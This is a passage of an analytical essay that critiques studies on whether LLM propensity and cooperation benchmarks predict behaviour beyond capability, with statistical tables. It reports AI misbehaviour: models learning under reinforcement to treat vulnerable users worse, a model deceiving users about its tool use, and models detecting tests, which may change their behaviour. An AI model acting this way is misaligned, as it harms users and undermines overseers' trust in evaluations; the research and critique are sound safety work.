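A harder test used six existing benchmarks that were not designed to measure propensities, including the LSAT and SAT entrance exams. It covered 12 models and three of the propensities.

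| Questions the classifier had to predict | Gain in AUROC | p | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar benchmarks | 0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| Questions from an unseen benchmark | 0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

The gain on unseen benchmarks is modest. Given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the classifier would put them in the correct order about two more times in a hundred. Many of the 12 models are related, and all were tested on the same six benchmarks, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

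This also differs from the increment in personnel selection, because the added ratings describe questions rather than models. An employer could similarly rate tasks on how much patience they need, to predict which ones a particular employee will get wrong. That might help with assigning work, but it wouldn't show which applicant to hire. When a classifier predicts a single model's answers, that model's propensity is the same for every question, so it can't help tell the questions apart.

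The study estimates a θ for each model and a band for each question, which is enough to compare models. Researchers could test whether models whose θ lies outside a question's band fail more often than equally capable models whose θ lies inside it.

### Harm after further training

Eshuijs and colleagues related existing benchmark scores to harmful behaviour that appeared after reinforcement learning. The scores describe the models before that training, so the design resembles testing job applicants before hiring them. But the study doesn't adjust for capability.

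In the advice setting, the sycophancy benchmark added a lot or a little to capability depending on how strongly the two correlate among the 11 models, which the study doesn't report. The table extends that calculation to the other two settings, using the same two values for the correlation with capability, −0.67 (from Ren and colleagues' larger panel) and −0.90. A negative correlation with harm means that less sycophantic models did less harm.

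| Setting | Capability and harm | Benchmark and harm | Partial correlation if −0.67 | Partial correlation if −0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.63 | 0.31 | −0.19 | −0.76 |
| General advice | 0.90 | −0.87 | −0.83 | −0.32 |
| Politics | 0.76 | −0.57 | −0.13 | 0.40 |

The benchmark adds a lot in the advice setting and little in the other two when the value from the larger panel is used. It adds the most in the therapy setting when the stronger value is used, and its direction reverses in politics. Even the −0.83 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to −0.96, and that interval generously assumes that the models are unrelated.

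The relation between capability and harm also changed with the setting. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the general chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer tended to cause more harm. An increment measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another, as Wiggins warned about psychological tests in 1973.

A model's behaviour before training wasn't enough to predict its behaviour afterwards either. At the start of training in the therapy setting, none of the 4-billion, 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-1.5 treated vulnerable users worse than others. By the end, the 4-billion version did this more than the two smallest Qwen models. A disposition to exploit users may become visible only once training rewards it, so any benchmark that records only current behaviour could miss it.

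### Cooperation scores and teamwork

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) comes closest to testing what cooperation scores add to capability. In the study, 41 downloadable models played six economic games. Copies of each model then worked in four teams to analyse data and write a scientific report, drawing on a shared computation budget. Another model graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness.

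Kumar and colleagues take the outcome from a different task than the disposition scores, unlike Yadav and colleagues, who used one game. Their capability controls are also broader than those of Wang and colleagues, covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, model size and whether the model reasons at length before answering. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition is "not reducible to general ability".

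Their results are less consistent than that. The next table shows how much each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a measure of a model's behaviour in a game rises by one standard deviation and the other variables in the regression stay the same.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort when the weakest player sets the payoff | 0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
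| Larger withdrawals from a pool that funds everyone's work | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Taking more of a shared resource | −0.065 | 0.651 | 0.043 |
| Taking more when others can punish it | 0.020 | −0.520 | 0.311 |
| Giving more to one's own group | −0.052 | 0.151 | −0.268 |

Larger withdrawals from the pool were the only behavior associated with worse results on all three outcomes. Models that gave more to their group wrote less accurate and less complete reports. If a single cooperative disposition helped teams, effort, restraint and generosity should all have helped.

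The weights of 0.651 and −0.520 are suspiciously large for an outcome that can only range from 0 to 1. The two games are almost the same apart from the punishment, so models probably behave similarly in both. Regression often gives overlapping predictors large weights with opposite signs, which are hard to interpret separately. A model that took one standard deviation more in both games would have a predicted quality only 0.13 higher.

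The effective sample is also smaller than the regression's 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, because the cooperation scores differ only between the 41 models. The published equation has no term for similarity among results from the same model, so the intervals are probably too narrow. If those results correlated at 0.2 after the controls, the intervals should be about four times as wide. The links between pool withdrawals and both quality and completeness would then remain statistically significant, but the link between effort and accuracy would not.

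With so few models, adding six game scores can also improve the fit by chance. Six columns of random numbers would, on average, explain about 17% of the variation between models that the five capability controls left unexplained. A developer would want to know how much the game scores improve predictions for new models, but Kumar and colleagues focus on the weight of each game.

They recommend the games as a quick way to screen models. But collecting a reliable set of scores takes about as long as running the science task three times. A developer could do that instead, so the games would need to predict later teamwork better than three trial runs do.

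### Behaviour in deployment

No published study appears to have tested whether a cooperation score predicts how AI agents behave in deployment, with or without adjusting for capability. The outcomes in the studies above all come from simulations or other tests. Wang and colleagues say that none of their outcomes estimates harm in deployment.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of misbehavior with real use, though the forecasts don't come from disposition scores. The OpenAI researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted how often the unreleased model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as deceiving users about its use of tools. After release, they graded real conversations the same way. Across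 three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is across 60 pairs, each combining a kind of misbehaviour with a model release, so it doesn't show that the method can rank models. Some kinds of misbehaviour are probably much more common than others in every model, which would produce a high correlation even if the forecasts missed most of the changes between models.

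For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues also made a more informative comparison, with a simple forecast that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than the simple forecast (p = 0.66), and it did better in only 11 of the 20 categories. But it did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was also more accurate than forecasts based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave (p = 0.047).

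The worst error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

This study tests incremental validity over past behaviour instead of over capability. Past behaviour was hard to improve on as a predictor, and a developer updating a product will usually have a record of it. A developer choosing a model from another company won't have that record, and the study doesn't show what would help in that case because it covers only OpenAI's GPT-5 series.

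Models may behave differently when they detect a test, and Williams and colleagues found that conventional tests are easy to detect. When they asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test or real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Companies have plenty of data on how people use their products, but much of it tracks the company's own goals. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a system meets those goals, but not, for example, whether it helps users check its answers. It adds that these data don't validate claims about alignment that rest on benchmarks. Patel (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, proposes ranking agents by how well their positions on known tasks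 predict their positions on new ones. So far this is a plan for a pilot study, and performance on new tasks would still not measure harm.

Outside researchers could do part of this testing with public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The simulation predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers could run the same conversations through models from many companies and check whether cooperation or safety scores help predict the results once capability is accounted for. To confirm that the results match real use, they would need misbehaviour rates from the companies' own records.
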